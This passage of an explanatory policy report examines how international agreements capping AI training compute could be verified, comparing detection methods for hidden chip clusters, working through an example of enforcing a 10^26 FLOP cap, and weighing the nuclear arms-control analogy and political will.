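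Layers can also reinforce one another, because a state that evades one may be caught by another. For example, sabotaging a chip's security features would involve people who could report it. A hardware specialist told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several approvals, so many people at the manufacturer would know about it. Similarly, a state could hide a data centre from satellites by building it underwater, but only a few companies have experience of this, and their staff might report it.

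Extra layers don't help if they all protect the same goal, because a state would cheat wherever detection was least likely.

### Searching for hidden clusters

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations with monitored chips, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of the attention went to monitored chips. As the compute needed to build dangerous models falls, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

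A search for hidden chips can begin with paperwork. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That number would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But knowing who owns a chip is not enough to locate it. In its survey of large data centres, Epoch AI located sites with only about 15 per cent of all the chips.

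A register could feasibly cover new chips from the factory onwards because so few companies are involved in making them. Besides TSMC, these include the three makers of high-bandwidth memory and ASML, the only firm that makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If every new chip went to a monitored site, the verifier would only have to find the chips that were already hidden when the agreement began.

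*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, also recommends tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret buildings. Its main reason is that developers are learning to train one model across many data centres, so a hidden cluster could be split between sites.

Physical searches depend mostly on heat and electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt per H100, so a site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts. Such a site can fit into 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling equipment, often including tall cooling towers. Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, so a tower beside such a small building would stand out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre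 container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

| Method | Smallest site it is likely to find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | About 10,000 H100s | The owner can build underground or underwater |
| Aircraft and drones | About the same, with sharper pictures | The state can close its airspace |
| Electricity records | About 10,000 H100s, but only as a lead | Smelters and cryptocurrency mines look similar, and the owner can generate its own power |
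| Ground sensors for vibration and noise | No fixed size, but the verifier must already suspect the site | The owner can dampen vibrations |
| Chip registers and sales records | No fixed size | They miss smuggled chips and older ones that nobody registered |
| Whistleblowers and other human sources | No fixed size, but small sites have fewer witnesses | The state can use a small, loyal team |
| Inspections | Any size, if inspectors know where to go | The state can refuse entry or hide a room |

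The figure for satellites comes from a single study, in which a program sorted images of buildings. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, but the sample included only four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. All the sizes in the table assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site with 100,000 H100s difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out a hidden site of that size.

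Combining methods still narrows the search. A building that looks ordinary from above may have an unusual electricity bill, which would give inspectors a reason to visit. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres.

Whether these methods are good enough depends on the rule. Four of the eight proposals would cap the compute for a training run, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 does about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so a secret run would need a cluster of roughly this size:

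| Cap | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 | Very large cooling equipment |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 | Slightly below the size satellites reliably detect |
| 10^25 FLOP | 790 | Similar to a hospital or supermarket |
| 10^24 FLOP | 79 | A container with air conditioning |

Satellites could therefore help enforce the highest cap but would help little with the lower ones. Even the 79,000 chips could go undetected if the owner divided them among a hundred sites and accepted slower training.

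### One rule, from declaration to verdict

Suppose two states agree that no training run may exceed 10^26 FLOP. One of them declares 100,000 H100s, including the 4,000 in the running example. Over a year, the verifier would do the following:

1. **Collect the declarations.** The state lists its clusters and what each one did, with hashes of the records. One entry is the 46-day run of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
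2. **Check that the entry is accurate.** The verifier picks random segments of the run and replays them on trusted computers.
3. **Check that the run obeys the cap.** The verifier calculates the compute from the confirmed model size and number of tokens. If the run started from an existing model, the verifier adds the compute that went into that model. This run is far below the cap.
4. **Look for undeclared work on the 100,000 chips.** Together they can do about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, so a secret run could reach the cap with 8 per cent of their time.
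5. **Look for hidden clusters.** A secret run could also reach the cap on 7,900 hidden chips.

The state might split the secret run evenly between declared and hidden chips. The verifier therefore applies the safety margin that Baker and colleagues suggest and looks for anything above 5 × 10^25 FLOP on either set of chips. It must now account for 96 per cent of the declared chips' time and rule out a hidden cluster of about 4,000 H100s.

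Power readings alone can't account for 96 per cent of chip time, so the verifier would have to add replays, taps or memory tests. Scher and Thiergart suggest making this easier by first excluding clusters that can't take part in a large training run, for instance because their outside connections are too slow. If this excluded 60,000 of the 100,000 chips, the verifier would need to account for only about 90 per cent of the remaining chips' time. Better methods of training over slow connections would make this exclusion less reliable.

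A hidden cluster of 4,000 H100s would draw about 4 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably, so the verifier would depend on the register. Suppose the register lists 104,000 chips delivered to the state. If inspectors ask to see 77 of them, chosen at random by serial number, they have a 95 per cent chance of asking for at least one of the 4,000 hidden chips. This check requires inspecting few chips, but it can't detect chips that were never on the register. The state could also train for two years on 2,000 hidden chips, so the verifier has to look for smaller clusters the longer the agreement lasts.

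### What is feasible, how soon and at what cost?

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives one of the more hopeful assessments, although it starts from pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers can train models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that agreements may have to cover secret military uses. It concludes that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute but could after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be very hard to verify, because states would be reluctant to let anyone examine the weapons.

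The plan has two versions. In one, the chips' existing confidential-computing features produce commitments to the data and code behind each computation. In the other, new devices on the network do this. Both versions need a neutral data centre to check the data against the rules without revealing it to either side. The states would build and guard this centre together.

| Source | Possible with present hardware | Time and cost of going further |
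|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool AI resources | Perhaps several months for devices outside the chip, and several years for new features in chips |
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors count chips and watch them with cameras | Years of research for most methods, but less than two to design and test one kind of flexHEG |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence | Technical layers need more research, and replacing 4 million insecure H100s would cost about $120 billion |
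| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Checks on the amount of compute and where it is, now or soon | From two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible |

The four assessments agree more than this range suggests. None of them claims that rival states could check every use of each other's AI chips today, and the optimistic estimates depend on full cooperation. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors who are allowed to enter a data centre, count the chips and install cameras don't need chips that report their own location.

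The main disagreement is over confidential computing. Harack and colleagues think progress could be rapid because leading chips already have it. Baker and colleagues doubt that the current versions are secure, and cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. The more recent physical attack on both companies' processors supports this caution. However, Harack and colleagues assume that inspectors would monitor the hardware continuously, which would make such an attack harder to hide.

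The estimate of several months for devices outside the chip also looks optimistic, since network taps were still prototypes in July 2026. The devices may be fairly simple, but the states would have to agree on designs, test the devices against determined attackers and manufacture them.

### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and allow the IAEA to inspect it. Inspectors check that the declarations are correct and complete. They rely on seals and tamper-evident cameras between visits, and officials from the host country accompany them on site. A refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation. If the agency finds a violation, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, but governments decide on any punishment.

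Most of this could carry over to AI. Inspectors could check a list of chips much as they check a list of fuel rods. The IAEA's experience also supports using several layers of verification. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work.

The comparison fails because a chip, unlike enriched uranium, shows no physical sign of what it was used for, so the verifier has to examine records and computations. The number of chips needed for a given AI capability also falls every year, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. States would have to keep lowering the cap to prevent the same capability, and each reduction would make hidden clusters harder to find. Baker and colleagues suggest that limits on making and buying chips could slow this process, though at a high cost.

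An AI agreement would also differ politically from the treaty, because it would have to apply its strictest checks to the US and China, which lead in AI. The treaty doesn't require the five nuclear powers it recognises, which include both countries, to open all their nuclear sites to inspectors.

The US-Soviet arms-control treaties are a closer precedent in this respect, since each superpower inspected the other directly. They also told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, which was arguably more sensitive than a data centre's address. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with helping to make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, told Congress the following year that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but that the treaty's successive checks were enough. But those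 inspectors were looking for missiles, which are much easier to identify than a forbidden computation.

### Is the obstacle technology or political will?

Koopmanschap and Barten make the strongest case that technology is not the main obstacle. If monitoring leaves doubts about a known data centre, the state can switch it off and inspectors can confirm that it stays off. By this reasoning, two governments that were frightened enough could control the chips they know about without new inventions. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 both led to fairly quick cooperation, in the first case between rivals.

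But switching data centres off would stop all their legitimate work, so governments would need an extraordinary reason to agree to it. Better technology reduces the political will required, because inspectors could check a data centre while it kept running and learn fewer of its secrets. It could also make possible agreements that governments would otherwise reject as too intrusive or too easy to cheat on.

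Political will also can't make up for a late start. Scher and Thiergart list several projects that have to start early, including flexHEGs, mutually trusted data centres and the tracking of existing chips. If governments waited for a crisis before funding them, they might have to choose between a shutdown and an agreement they couldn't fully verify. Political will is probably the main constraint on a simple rule, such as a limit on the number of chips in declared data centres, but the cap on training runs in the example would also require technology that isn't ready.

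Known funding has been small compared with the task. Baker and colleagues mention philanthropic funding of $4.1 million for flexHEG research in 2024 and a further $2 million to $10 million, announced in 2025, for hardware mechanisms more generally. Even the most optimistic estimate reported by the UN Scientific Advisory Board is in the tens of millions. Governments have contributed in smaller ways. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested confidential computing in a pilot project with Anthropic, an AI developer, and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software.

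Diplomacy has moved a little further. In September 2026, after a summit between the US and Chinese presidents, the US announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such talks don't require either country to open its data centres, but officials could use them to agree on what a declaration should contain, or to plan a joint test of a network tap, long before either side is ready to accept a cap.
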